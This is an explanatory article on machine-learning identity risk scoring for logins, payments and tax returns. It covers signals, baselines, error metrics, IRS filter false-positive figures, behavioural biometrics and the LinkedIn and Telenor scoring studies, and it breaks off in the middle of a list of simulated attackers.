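# Machine-learning behavioural analytics in identity risk scoring: anomaly detection, false positives and unequal lockouts

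## What identity risk scoring does and how its errors are counted

Identity risk scoring uses software to estimate how likely it is that a login, payment or application comes from someone other than the rightful person. The software calculates a number, the identity risk score, from details such as the network address, the device, the time of day and the pace of activity. Banks, online services, employers and government agencies use these scores to decide whether to let someone through, ask for more proof or stop them.

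Identity risk scoring exists because a correct password is weak evidence of who is logging in. People reuse passwords, criminals steal and trade them, and some are easy to guess. A second proof of identity at every login, such as a code sent to a phone, would help, but few people opt for one. *Is This Really You?* (Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth, 2020) cites a figure of fewer than 10 percent of active Google accounts in January 2018. Scoring is a compromise in which most people get in with a password alone and only an event that looks risky triggers a further check. Whether it is a good compromise depends on how often the system picks the wrong events.

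### One login, from password to decision

Suppose a customer signs in to an online shop from a hotel in another city. As she types her correct password, the service also records information that her browser and connection reveal anyway. Wiefling and colleagues tested five kinds of this information at eight large services: the IP address (the number of an internet connection, which also indicates a rough location), the user agent (a line of text identifying the browser and operating system), the language setting, the display resolution and the time.

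The service compares these values with a baseline, a record of normal behaviour for a user, group or device. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the bank Wells Fargo in which a user's baseline covers the previous 14 days by default. The baseline includes the number of applications, IP addresses and devices that have appeared with the user's credentials, and the share of login attempts that succeeded. In the hotel case, the IP address is new, but the phone, browser and language are the usual ones.

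The system computes a score from these differences and acts if the score exceeds a threshold. Many services use two thresholds, which divide scores into low, medium and high. A customer with a low score gets straight in and never learns that she was scored. A medium score typically leads to an extra check, such as a code sent to her email address or phone or a puzzle to show that she is not a program, or just to a warning message. A high score can lead to a block, though Wiefling and colleagues describe outright blocks as rare because a legitimate user blocked by mistake has no way to recover.

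One organisation can compute the score while another sets the thresholds. Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies* describes a workplace sign-in product in which Microsoft supplies a risk level, defined as "the probability that the given authentication request isn't authorized". The employer that bought the product decides whether each level should trigger access, a second factor, a fresh login or a block.

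The same login can therefore be accepted by one service and challenged by another. Between December 2017 and March 2018, Wiefling and colleagues spent weeks building up a normal history for invented users in Cologne, then logged in from elsewhere, with roughly one invented user per location. Google, Amazon and LinkedIn demanded more proof when the login came from Paris. GOG.com, a games shop, demanded it even for a new IP address in the same building. Facebook, Steam, Twitch and iCloud asked for nothing more even when the login came from Oregon, at least when only the IP address changed. An outsider could not have guessed where each service set its threshold, and the services may well behave differently now.

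*Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) gives banks a formal way to choose between accepting, challenging and rejecting a user. The system first converts the evidence into a probability that the person is an impostor, then picks the action with the lowest expected cost, which includes the user's inconvenience. The first step matters because many scores in use are not probabilities.

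Scoring can also continue after login. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, permit services to monitor a session for signs such as a changed typing rhythm or an unexpected location. If a service detects possible fraud, the guidelines recommend that it ask the user to log in again, end the session or notify staff. They do not allow a low risk score to replace a password or other authentication factor, and they require providers to assess whether their fraud indicators work and how they might harm users.

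### Where organisations use it, and against whom

The threat at consumer logins is account takeover, in which someone uses another person's account without permission. The attacker often already has the right password. In credential stuffing, a program tries passwords leaked from one service on many others, which works because people reuse them. In phishing, a fake message or website tricks the owner into typing the password. In password spraying, the attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts, so that no single account has a suspicious number of failed logins.

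Workplace logins face the same attacks, aimed at company files and systems. Employers also face malicious insiders, and Gartner (2018), a market research firm, ranked detecting them first among the uses that enterprises wanted from behavioural analytics. Insider threats are hard to classify as identity risks, because an employee who copies files before leaving is who she claims to be. A detector of odd behaviour may be right to flag her even though nobody is impersonating her.

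For payments, the system assesses the transaction rather than the login, because a fraudster may already control the account or may hold stolen card details. It estimates whether the owner would send this amount to this recipient.

An application for a new account is harder to score in one respect, because the applicant has no history with the organisation to use as a personal baseline. A fraudster may apply with a stolen identity, meaning the name, birth date and identity number of a real person, or with a synthetic identity, which combines real and invented details to create a fictional person. For example, a synthetic identity might pair a genuine Social Security number with a made-up name. The victim of a stolen identity eventually complains, but there may be nobody to report a synthetic one, and the loss can be mistaken for an ordinary bad debt.

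People use stolen identities in benefit and tax claims for the same reason they use them in applications, but here the government pays. *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), an audit by the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes the typical case, in which someone files a return under another person's Social Security number to collect the refund. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had 76 identity theft filters for the 2025 filing season. It generally holds the refund on any return the filters select until it can establish that the return is genuine.

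### Rules, anomaly detectors and trained models

A rule is a condition that a person wrote. The simplest rules check an event against a list of known threats, such as devices previously used in fraud. Others use a short calculation, for example to flag two logins within an hour from cities too far apart for anyone to travel between in that time. Rules are easy to explain to the person who has to act on them. But Ghantasala and colleagues point out that rules cover only what defenders already know, and that attackers who understand them keep their activity just under the limits.

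Anomaly detection without labels needs no examples of fraud. The system learns from ordinary records what is common and gives each new event an anomaly score, a number for how unusual it is. This score does not measure risk, although it is easily mistaken for a risk score. A quarter-end batch job may be the most unusual event on the network all month and still be legitimate, while a patient thief who works office hours from a nearby address may get a low score. The detector cannot tell an attack from unusual but legitimate activity, so a person or another system has to make that distinction.

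A model trained on labelled fraud learns which combinations of signals went with fraud in past events that investigators or victims have sorted into fraudulent and legitimate. Its output can come much closer to a real probability, but it depends on the labels. Undetected fraud is marked as legitimate in the training data, and a new kind of attack may resemble nothing in that data.

Deployed products mix these freely. Microsoft's list of risk detections for the product described above covers both user accounts and individual sign-ins. One detection, for leaked credentials, fires only when a password found in a breach matches the user's current one. Another detects impossible travel. A third, for "unfamiliar sign-in properties", compares a sign-in with the user's own history and stays off for at least five days while the system learns a new user's habits. Some detections run in real time, but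 others run only after the sign-in, too late to stop it.

Ghantasala and colleagues instead use the approaches in sequence. An anomaly detector picks out unusual logins, experts inspect them and write rules that label events by type of threat, and a second model is trained on the labelled events. They present this as a design and don't claim that it catches attacks better than existing methods.

The industry uses two names for identity risk scoring. Risk-based authentication is scoring at login, used to decide whether the password is enough. User and entity behaviour analytics, or UEBA, is the broader monitoring of what accounts and machines do, usually inside an organisation and usually to produce alerts for security staff. Cloudflare's *What is UEBA?* traces the term to Gartner in 2015; the "entities" are devices such as servers, routers and phones, which the older phrase "user behaviour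 analytics" left out. Gartner predicted in 2018 that UEBA would stop being a separate market by 2021 and become part of other security products. UEBA and risk-based authentication overlap because a company can start by showing a score to its analysts and later use the same score to trigger extra checks at login.

### Counting the errors

Each event is either fraudulent or legitimate, and the system either flags it or lets it pass, so any detector has four possible outcomes. The counts here are invented examples for a service with 10,000 logins in a day.

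| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 66 (true positives) | 34 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Legitimate | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 264 | 9,736 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all events that are fraudulent, which here is 100 out of 10,000, or 1 percent. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of fraudulent events that the system flags. Here the system flagged 66 out of 100, or 66 percent, and let the other 34 through.

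The false positive rate is the share of legitimate events that the system flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2 percent. It measures how often honest customers can expect to be flagged, and comparing it between groups shows which customers face more false alarms. It does not measure how serious the consequences are, because some customers enter a code and carry on, while others no longer have the phone that receives the code and are locked out.

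Precision is the share of flagged events that are fraudulent, here 66 out of 264, or 25 percent. It matters most to the analyst who has to work through the alerts, three out of four of which are false.

This system has a false positive rate of 2 percent, and 75 percent of its alerts are false. Both figures count the same 198 wrongly flagged logins. The first is their share of all legitimate logins and the second is their share of all flagged logins. The gap between the two grows as fraud gets rarer. Statisticians call the second figure the false discovery rate, which is 100 percent minus the precision.

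TIGTA's audit found that 52 percent of the returns selected by the IRS's identity theft filters in 2024 were legitimate. These legitimate returns, about 2.4 million, made up 1.4 percent of the 163.5 million returns filed that year. The false positive rate would be very slightly higher, because it divides by legitimate returns only. The audit does not describe the filters as learned models, but both rates are calculated the same way for any detector.

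Official sources often depart from the standard definition of "false positive rate", which can mislead readers. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers within the IRS, published *IRS Fraud Detection* in late 2018. It defines the rate as legitimate returns selected divided by all returns selected, and reports 81 percent from January to October 2018 for filters aimed at refund fraud other than identity theft. Under the standard definition, 81 percent would mean that the IRS had stopped four out of five legitimate returns in the country. For the identity theft filters, the Taxpayer Advocate Service complained that a "false positive rate" goal of nearly 50 percent "lacks ambition". The IRS's replies used the abbreviation FDR, and TIGTA uses the term "false detection rate".

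Even when the terms are agreed, the error rate depends on which cases the denominator includes. In a worked example from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS selects 100 returns, 80 of them legitimate, and clears 20 of the legitimate ones within two weeks. The share of false selections is 80 percent. The IRS also reported an "operational performance rate", which subtracts the 20 quick clearances from the numerator but not the denominator, giving 60 percent. The Advocate wanted them subtracted from both, giving 60 out of 80, or 75 percent, which is the share of returns still on hold that are legitimate.

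Some news reports also misstate error rates. Of the returns the IRS selected, 55 percent were legitimate in 2023 and 52 percent in 2024, a drop of three percentage points. Bloomberg Law's *IRS Prevents Loss of $7 Billion With Identity Theft Detection* (2026) instead reported that the agency had reduced the rate at which it selected legitimate returns "by 52%".

All of these measures assume that someone eventually finds out which events were fraudulent. For 2024, TIGTA lists 4.4 million selected returns and only 185,000 confirmed cases of identity theft as of late December. Subtracting those cases and the 2.4 million legitimate returns leaves about 1.8 million that the IRS had neither cleared nor confirmed, so the 52 percent does not imply a precision of 48 percent. Some of these returns came from thieves who never answered the letter asking them to verify their identity. Others may have come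 from honest people who could not get through the process, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service warned in 2018 that the IRS had not done the research to tell the two groups apart. When a filer cannot prove her identity, the IRS stops processing the return and puts an identity theft marker on the account, so an honest filer who fails the check may never be counted as a false positive.

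## The signals a system records and the baselines it builds

A login gives a service far more data than it can use. For *What's in Score for Website Users*, Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021) recorded 247 features of each of 9,555 successful logins by 780 users of an e-learning site for medical students between August 2018 and June 2020. To count as useful, a feature had to take more than ten different values, so that an attacker could not simply guess the right one, and had to widen the gap between the average risk scores of real students and simulated attackers. The simulated attackers already had the password and used a location, browser and device like the victim's.

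Only 35 features passed, and just one of them, the IP address, was good enough to use alone. Seven others worked well alongside it, and the server measures all of them itself: the internet provider, the region, the hour of login, the hour together with the weekday, and the connection's round-trip time at three levels of rounding. The remaining 27, such as screen size and language, come from the browser, which an attacker controls. Most of the students lived in the same city, which made them harder to tell apart than the customers of a large online service and meant the data could not show whether the country of login is useful.

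### Network signals

Lookup databases link an IP address to a provider, a country and an approximate location. An attacker cannot claim the victim's address, because the service's replies would go to the victim. But he can rent a nearby address from a VPN, which relays traffic through its own servers so that websites see the server's address instead of the user's. Matching the victim's region and provider is harder than matching the country, because he needs a connection from the right company in the right place.

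Honest users' IP addresses change when they travel or switch from home Wi-Fi to mobile data, and users also share addresses with strangers. *GuardSec* (2026) describes a fraud-checking website for African users with 5,520 recorded interactions. Of the IP addresses, 4.2 percent had abuse reports, mostly because they belonged to shared networks such as university campuses and cyber-cafés. A student on such a network can look risky because of something another student did.

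Round-trip time is how long a packet of data takes to travel from the server to the user's device and back. It shows the maximum distance between them. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds comes from at most 1,000 km away. If a thief on another continent rents an IP address in the victim's city, his device still replies slowly, and he needs a device near the victim to get a faster reply.

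Round-trip times also vary for honest users, however, especially on mobile connections. Wiefling and colleagues took five measurements at each login and kept the shortest, but the signal still caused many false positives. They combined the round-trip time, rounded to ten milliseconds, with the IP address and set the threshold to catch 80 percent of the attackers. The typical student then faced an extra check every 1.5 logins, compared with every four logins when the hour of login replaced the round-trip time.

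### Device and browser signals

The user agent did much better, with one extra check every twelve logins, but only when the system split it into parts. When the system compared it as a single line of text, it led to a check every three logins. A browser update changes the version number, so the whole line no longer matches the history, even though the browser name, operating system and device type still do. A new phone can change all of these at once.

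An attacker can copy a user agent with almost no effort. Sites can also have the browser draw a hidden picture, which varies slightly with the graphics hardware. Such fingerprints are harder to fake, but in this study they separated students from attackers less well than the user agent did and led to extra checks more often.

The session cookie, a small file the site stores in the browser, performed best of the browser signals. Wiefling and colleagues nevertheless advise against using it, or at least urge great care, because the scoring methods they tested cannot cancel an old cookie. A thief who steals one along with the password therefore looks like a returning user.

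### Timing and actions after login

The hours and weekdays of a user's logins reveal a routine. An attacker who learns the routine can imitate it by waiting for the right time to log in. A night shift, an exam period or a change of time zone disrupts the routine of a legitimate user. *AdaptAuth* (2025), a design for password logins, also checks for mismatched clocks and unusual shifts in time zone.

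Systems record the frequency of activity to detect automated attacks. In *Trackly*, Haque, Rahman and Sarker (2026) describe a system made entirely of hand-written rules, each of which adds points to a risk score when it fires. More than 50 actions in under a minute add 0.2. More than three accounts on one IP address within a short time add 0.3, which is enough for an alert. An attacker can avoid both rules by slowing down and spreading attempts over many addresses. Four customers at a cyber-café could trigger the second rule by logging in to the same online shop within minutes of each other.

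*Behavioral Authentication for Security and Safety*, a review of the field by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), argues that thieves find it harder to disguise what they do after login, because they have come to take something. A thief may have the right device and address, but at some point he has to add a payee, change the contact details or download the files. But honest people also do these things when they move house or start a new job, and the signal appears only after the thief has got into the account.

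### Typing, touch and mouse movement

Behavioural biometrics are measurements of how a person types, swipes or moves a mouse. The system records when the person presses and releases each key, and the path and speed of touch and mouse movements. An attacker who has only the password does not know the owner's typing rhythm, although malware on the owner's device could record it. The rhythm changes if the owner injures a hand, and there is none to record if a password manager fills in the password.

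Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which they find by adjusting the threshold until the system rejects the same share of genuine users as it accepts of impostors. At an equal error rate of 5 percent, the system rejects 5 percent of genuine users (the false positive rate) and accepts 5 percent of impostors. Three studies from autumn 2026 report very different figures: *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues), *FBAN* (Xiong, Miyaji and Chen) and *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication* (Li, Devlen and Hou).

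| Study | People | Input for one decision | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson and colleagues, typing | 85 | one password of roughly 6 to 12 characters | 14.6–27.2% in the same week, 25.5–37.1% seven weeks later |
| Xiong and colleagues, touch | 470 | three swipes | 1.18% |
| Xiong and colleagues, touch, second data set | 41 | three swipes | 1.65% |
| Li and colleagues, mouse | 10 to 28 in each of four data sets | 125 recorded cursor positions | 0.59–12.70% |

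The figures are probably low in large part because the tests were easy. Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues (2022), in *FETA*, collected swipes from 515 people over 31 days to measure how much test design affects results. Choosing the training swipes at random, instead of taking the earliest ones, shifted the equal error rate by 3.8 percentage points. Training the model on swipes from the same people who later played the impostors shifted it by 2.55 points. In a common test design, these and other choices together shifted it by 8.9 points. Xiong and colleagues used data from the 470 iPhone users in this collection. Their impostors appear in both the training and test data, and they do not report separating the training and test data by date.

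In three of their four data sets, Li and colleagues trained on the first two-thirds of each session and tested on the last third, so the user's behaviour had little time to change. Their best result, 0.59 percent, comes from 21 people who each used their own computer, with a model that used the cursor's position on the screen. Without that information the best figure was 2.41 percent, so the model may partly have recognised the computer rather than the person. Their worst result, 12.70 percent, comes from the only test with sessions labelled as an impostor's, which makes it the closest of the four to account takeover.

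The typing study is the strictest about time and uses the least input. Its models might improve with more training, since Parkinson and colleagues used a single consumer graphics card and about 51 people at a time. But at a threshold that admits 1 percent of impostors, the best of the four methods they tested rejected about 80 percent of genuine attempts, too many for a bank to use it. Even in the favourable touch test, a threshold that admits 0.1 percent of impostors rejects 9 percent of genuine input. At that rate, someone who makes 90 swipes, enough for 30 decisions, would be falsely rejected nearly three times on average. Typing and touch can add evidence to a score, but these figures do not justify locking anyone out on that evidence alone.

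### Three kinds of baseline

A system judges whether a new value is suspicious by comparing it with a baseline. The most obvious baseline is the user's own history, which may show, for example, that a customer always uses the same laptop. A peer-group baseline compares the user with similar people. An accountant who works until midnight at the end of the year is doing something unusual for her but normal for the finance department. A whole-population baseline covers everyone on the service. If a browser version is new to one account but appeared on thousands of others the same week, the likely cause is an update.

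Each baseline also needs a time window. The Wells Fargo design uses the previous 14 days, while Haque and colleagues use the last ten sessions. Ten sessions cover ten days for someone who logs in daily and most of a year for someone who logs in monthly. With a 14-day window, a customer who logs in monthly usually has no history when she logs in. A long window, however, keeps a phone on the list of familiar devices long after she has sold it.

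Small details of a rule can matter as much as the window. In the same system, a login gets 0.2 points if its country appears in fewer than 80 percent of the last ten sessions. Taken literally, this means someone who splits her time equally between Germany and France triggers the rule in both countries.

New users have a cold start, the period before the system has enough history for a reliable baseline. How long it lasts depends on the signal. For network and browser signals, Wiefling and colleagues found that one stored login was enough to catch over 99.45 percent of their simulated attackers while challenging the typical student at fewer than half of her logins. To catch 99.92 percent, the system needed ten stored logins.

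Systems take longer to learn how a person types and moves a mouse. In 2020, Solano, Tengana and colleagues tested a model on 89 people whose logins lasted under 30 seconds on average (*A Few-Shot Practical Behavioral Biometrics Model for Login Authentication in Web Applications*). The model rejected 18 percent of genuine attempts after three training logins, 11 percent after five and 8 percent after seven. It missed about 23 percent of attacks at all three stages.

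Solano and colleagues then tried the five-login version on a week of bank data, and it rejected 25 percent of the logins they assumed were genuine. They suspect that password managers and keyboard shortcuts left too little behaviour to measure, though some accounts may have had several users. Only about 14,000 of the bank's 380,000 logins that week came from customers who logged in more than five times. Changing a password can bring back part of the cold-start problem. In a pilot with 21 people, the model rejected 36 percent of genuine logins after users switched to different credentials.

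Until a user has her own baseline, a service can compare her behaviour with that of her peer group or the whole population. It could also wait for more logins before judging anyone, but Solano and colleagues point out that each extra login is another chance for an attack to enter the training data unnoticed. The system would then treat the attacker's behaviour as normal and might even flag the account's owner.

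For the same reason, a system should keep flagged events out of the baseline, at least at first. If it excludes them permanently, it will flag a customer with a new phone at every login. A reasonable compromise is to add the event once she passes an extra check, although a thief who has also obtained her one-time code will then get his own device added to the baseline.

### The impossible travel rule

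The impossible travel rule compares two consecutive sessions and calculates how fast the user would have had to move between them. Haque and colleagues publish their version in full. The system looks up the latitude φ and longitude λ of both IP addresses and calculates the distance d over the Earth's surface, whose radius is 6,371 km:

a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2)

d = 2 · 6,371 km · arcsin(√a)

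The rule divides the distance d by the hours between the end of the last session and the new login. A speed above 1,000 km/h, slightly faster than an airliner, triggers it. For London (51.5° N, 0.1° W) and New York (40.7° N, 74.0° W), a is about 0.179 and d is about 5,570 km, so a gap shorter than about five and a half hours triggers the rule. In these invented cases, the customer's last session ended in London.

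| Next login | Distance | Gap | Speed | Rule triggered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer in New York after a flight | 5,570 km | 9 hours | 619 km/h | No |
| Customer at home, using a VPN server in New York | 5,570 km | 30 minutes | 11,140 km/h | Yes |
| Customer at home, address lookup wrong by 100 km | 100 km | 5 minutes | 1,200 km/h | Yes |
| Thief in Paris | 344 km | 30 minutes | 688 km/h | No |

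The VPN user has not travelled, but this system adds 0.4 to her score for impossible travel, 0.2 for the unfamiliar country and 0.1 for the VPN itself. The total of 0.7 is well above the high-risk threshold of 0.5. If she switches the VPN off and soon logs in again, her location will again appear to change impossibly fast.

VPNs are too common to treat as unusual. On the site that *GuardSec* describes, 23.4 percent of sessions came from addresses listed as VPNs or proxies, although visitors to a security tool may use them more than most people do. Haque and colleagues suggest exempting known company VPNs. They report 45 false positives in tests on synthetic data, 18 of them from VPN use. However, in every test scenario with planted anomalies, the reported number of false positives equals the number of anomalies that the rules missed. The false positive figures are therefore probably counts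 of missed anomalies, in which case the reported false positive rate of 2.25 percent does not measure how often the rules flag honest VPN users.

### The privacy cost of login histories

To recognise a customer's usual connection, a service has to store a history of where she logs in from, sometimes for years. *Privacy Considerations for Risk-Based Authentication Systems* (Wiefling, Tolsdorf and Lo Iacono, 2023) describes three dangers of keeping these records. The service may use them for something else, such as advertising, as has happened with phone numbers that people gave for security codes. It may have to hand them to a government or another third party. Criminals may also steal them and use them to imitate the victims' usual logins on other websites. The records reflect where victims live and when they work, which are much harder to change than a stolen password.

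Hashing is a partial remedy. A hash function turns an address into a string of fixed length that nobody can directly reverse. The same address always gives the same string, so hashing doesn't change the scores. But IPv4, the older and still common type of IP address, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a thief can hash them all and look up the matches. To prevent this, the service can add a long secret text, known as a salt, to each address before hashing it. The service has to recognise when two accounts share an address, so it must use the same salt for every user, and a thief who also steals the salt can undo the protection for everyone.

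Truncation deletes the end of the address, including information needed for the score. Using the data from the 780 students, Wiefling and colleagues found that a service could safely remove only three of the 32 bits, which leaves each address indistinguishable from just seven others. They also tried adding artificial entries so that at least two users shared every address. The history grew by 41 percent, and the system caught fewer of the attackers who imitated their victims. Another option is to keep only the region and provider instead of the address.

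Typing and touch records are at least as personal. Xiong and colleagues' touch system scores swipes in encrypted form, so the server never receives the raw data. One decision takes 73 seconds, compared with about half a second without encryption. The encrypted version is too slow for a login but might do for an occasional check during a session.

Many users also have a legal right to have their data deleted. If they use that right, they may lose their baseline and the protection it gives against someone who has their password.

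## Scoring a login against the user's own history

A service that has recorded a customer's usual connection and browser still has to decide how much a change in either should count. The crudest method is to count how many features of a new login match the customer's history. Wiefling and colleagues tested a version modelled on OpenAM, a free login system, which calculates the share of features that have appeared anywhere in that history. This method gives a match on a browser that a third of all customers use the same weight as a match on one that almost nobody uses.

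Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, proposed a score that also considers how common each value is among all users, and tested it on LinkedIn logins. This score has become the standard method in research on risk-based authentication. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, ran it on a year of logins to the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor. They write that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn probably use it in some form.

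### Deriving the score

Suppose someone enters the correct password for account u, and the service records features x, such as the IP address and the browser. The service wants to know how much more likely an attack is than a legitimate login, given what it has recorded. In symbols, with a vertical bar meaning "given", this is the ratio

P(attack | x, u) / P(legitimate | x, u)

Nobody can measure this directly. Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, turns it into

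[P(x, u | attack) / P(x, u | legitimate)] · [P(attack) / P(legitimate)]

The right-hand bracket compares the total number of attacks with the total number of legitimate logins. It is the same for every login, so the service can leave it out and adjust the threshold instead. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more attacks at the same false positive rate than the ratio in the left-hand bracket. But this holds only if the probabilities are exact, and a service has to estimate them from a handful of logins per user.

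To make the estimates possible, Freeman and colleagues first separate the features from the account:

[P(x | u, attack) / P(x | u, legitimate)] · [P(u | attack) / P(u | legitimate)]

Treating the features as independent lets the service calculate a ratio for each one and multiply the results. But the features are not quite independent. Mobile browsers, for example, are more common on phone networks, so when a customer switches from her laptop to her phone, her browser and network may both change, and the score counts one change twice.

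They also assume that the attacker's features are unrelated to the victim. That is reasonable for credential stuffing, because the attacker's program runs on whatever machines he has. The assumption fails for a phisher who records the victim's browser details along with her password and then copies those details.

With these assumptions, the service needs to know how often attackers use a given address or browser. Few services have seen enough attacks to count. Bayes' theorem helps again, because the frequency of a value among attackers is proportional to its frequency among all logins multiplied by its reputation, meaning the probability that a login with this value is an attack. Reputation can come from a list of abusive IP addresses. A service without such data can treat all values as equally suspicious and drop the term, as the Telenor study did in most of its tests. What remains is

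S = [p(x₁) / p(x₁ | u, legitimate)] · [p(x₂) / p(x₂ | u, legitimate)] · … · [p(u | attack) / p(u | legitimate)]

For each feature, the service divides the value's share of all logins by its share of this user's own logins. It multiplies these ratios together, then by a factor that depends only on the account, to get the score S. The calculation needs no examples of account takeover, so a new service that has never investigated one can use it. Because the derivation drops several constants, S is not a probability, and a score of 100 does not mean that the odds of an attack are 100 to 1.

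### A familiar and an unfamiliar login

In this invented example, the service uses only the internet provider and the browser, and the final factor is 1. The customer nearly always logs in from home with the same browser.

| Feature of the login | Share of all logins | Share of her logins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her usual provider | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Her usual browser | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
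| A new provider | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 |
| A new browser | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 |

Her usual login scores 0.20/0.80 × 0.30/0.90 = 0.083. A login with both features changed scores 0.05/0.005 × 0.10/0.01 = 100, or 1,200 times as much. If she takes her own laptop to a friend's house, only the provider is new and the score is 10 × 0.33 = 3.3. A threshold of 10 would let her log in there without an extra check, but would trigger one for a stranger who has her password but neither her provider nor her browser.

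If the new provider accounts for only 0.1 percent of all logins, its ratio is 0.001/0.005 = 0.2, which lowers the score even though she has never used it. Without reputation data, the formula assumes that attackers use providers and browsers in the same proportions as everyone else, so it treats an attack from an obscure provider as unlikely. How well the score handles rare values therefore depends heavily on small numbers such as 0.005, which the service has to make up.

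### Smoothing: probabilities for values a user has never had

A customer who has never used a provider has used it in 0 percent of her logins, and the formula would divide by zero. Smoothing solves this by setting aside some probability for values that have not appeared yet. If the history contains N logins, c of them with a particular value, the simple estimate is c/N. Freeman and colleagues assume that there are also M unseen values. They estimate

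c/N · (1 − M/(N + M)) for a value that has appeared, and 1/(N + M) for each value that has not

The first expression simplifies to c/(N + M), so the method amounts to adding one imaginary login for each unseen value. In their example, a history contains nine logins from nine different addresses, and M is 3, so every address, known or unseen, gets a probability of 1/12.

The same arithmetic shows why a cold start is hard. With M still at 3, after a user's first login, her known address and an unseen one each have a probability of 1/4, so the address can't distinguish her from a thief. After ten logins from the same address, the probabilities are 10/13 and 1/13.

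A new address from the customer's usual provider is much less surprising than one from a country she has never visited, so Freeman and colleagues smooth at several levels instead of treating all unseen addresses alike. Suppose three of the nine logins came from one provider. They add one imaginary login to that provider, which gives an unseen address a probability of 1/4 within the provider, and multiply by the provider's share of logins, 3/9, to get 1/12. An address from a new country has no known provider or country to fall back on. M counts one unseen address for every known provider, one for a new provider in every known country and one for a new country. Here M is 9, and the probability is 1/18.

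They decided that even this probability was too high for new countries, because 1/18 is half the probability of a known address at the most common provider, and they thought the real difference in risk was much greater. So they assumed many more unseen addresses, as many at each level as the service had already recorded there. With the same signals and a false positive rate of 10 percent, this change raised the share of LinkedIn takeovers that the best version of the score caught from 43 to 88 percent.

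The same approach works for browsers. *Risk-Based Authentication for OpenStack* (2023) describes a working version of the score, built for the cloud software OpenStack, that splits the user agent into browser, operating system and device.

### How the final factor treats people who rarely log in

The final factor, p(u | attack) / p(u | legitimate), compares how often attackers choose this account with how often its owner logs in. A service that doesn't know which accounts attackers prefer can assume they choose all accounts equally often. The numerator is then 1 divided by the number of users, and the denominator is the user's share of all logins.

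In a service with 100 users and 1,000 logins in total, the numerator is 1/100 = 0.01 for every user. For a user with one login, the denominator is 1/1,000 = 0.001, so the factor is 10. For a user with ten logins, the denominator is 0.01, so the factor is 1. If their feature ratios are identical, the user with one login scores ten times higher. With the ratios of the familiar login above, the scores are 0.83 for a user with one login, 0.083 for a user with ten and 0.0083 for a user with 100.

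These numbers follow from the formula alone and are not findings of either study. The logic is sound if thieves try every account equally often, because a larger share of the logins to a rarely used account would then come from thieves. But the owner of such an account, who already has a short history, faces extra checks even though she has done nothing unusual.

A service can also estimate how attractive each account is to thieves. Freeman and colleagues suggest that a social network could base this on the number of connections and followers and how much the user posts. A neglected account with few contacts might then get a lower score.

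### What the score caught at LinkedIn

Freeman and colleagues used logins from July to December 2014 as the history and tested the score on logins from the following six months. The test data contained about 300,000 legitimate logins and two kinds of real attack. LinkedIn had mostly blocked the first, a single attack by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The second kind consisted of account compromises that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed, all of which had got past the company's existing defences.

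The first method tried, a hand-written rule that flags any login from a country new to the user, caught 99 percent of the botnet attack but only 6.7 percent of the compromised accounts, and it flagged 3.7 percent of legitimate logins. The new score used the IP address and the user agent. Its best version used logistic regression (a simple model trained on labelled examples) to weight each part of the formula. That version caught 89 percent of all attacks at a false positive rate of 10 percent, compared with 75 percent when the weights were equal.

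The researchers also simulated four attackers, all of whom had the password, and repeated the tests without reputation data.

| Attack | Caught at a 10% false positive rate | Caught without reputation data |
|---|---|---|
| Real botnet | 95% | 99% |
| Real compromised accounts | 77% | 60% |
| Simulated: a script running on rented servers | 100% | 99% |
| Simulated: a botnet with varied browsers | 99% | 97% |
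| Simulated: addresses in the victim's country | 99% | 80% |
| Simulated: victim's country and exact user agent | 74% | 19% |

An IP address's reputation hardly matters against crude attacks, but it is vital against an attacker who imitates the victim. Once he has copied her browser's characteristics, only the IP address stands out, because she hasn't used it before. Legitimate users often log in from new addresses too, so it helps to know whether others have used this one for abuse.

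A false positive rate of 10 percent is high, though Freeman and colleagues call it "arbitrary yet reasonable". They left out accounts with no login in the previous six months, so the figure does not cover the people with the least history. LinkedIn never used the experimental scores on live logins.

### A year of logins at Telenor

The LinkedIn test measured how many attacks the score can catch, but not how the score would affect customers. Wiefling and colleagues studied this with data from Telenor's single sign-on service, which gives customers one login for several services, including cloud storage and bills. Between February 2020 and February 2021, the service recorded 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users. 12.5 million attempts succeeded, and Telenor's security team confirmed 87 of those as account takeovers.

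Most customers had little login history. They averaged 3.8 logins, with a median of two, although one user logged in 5,972 times. Based on the usual gap between logins, 48.3 percent of users logged in less than once a month and 22.4 percent logged in daily.

The researchers used the IP address with its provider and country, and the user agent with its browser, operating system and device type. They gave the full address a weight of 0.6, the provider 0.3 and the country 0.1, with a similar split for the user agent. The weights they calculated with Freeman's method were very close to those from the earlier study of medical students, and they used the earlier weights so that they could compare results. They assumed that attackers target all users equally often. They therefore calculated the score with the formula above, including weights but not reputation.

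They tested it against four attackers, who all know the password:

- The naive attacker logs in from anywhere in the world. Half of these simulated attacks used random addresses and browsers, and the other half used those that appeared most often in real attacks.
- The VPN attacker knows the victim's country. He uses an address there that is on a list of known attack addresses, together with a popular browser.
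- The targeted attacker also knows the victim's location, device and browser. The researchers simulated him with the commonest combinations of address and browser among failed logins from known attack addresses in the country.
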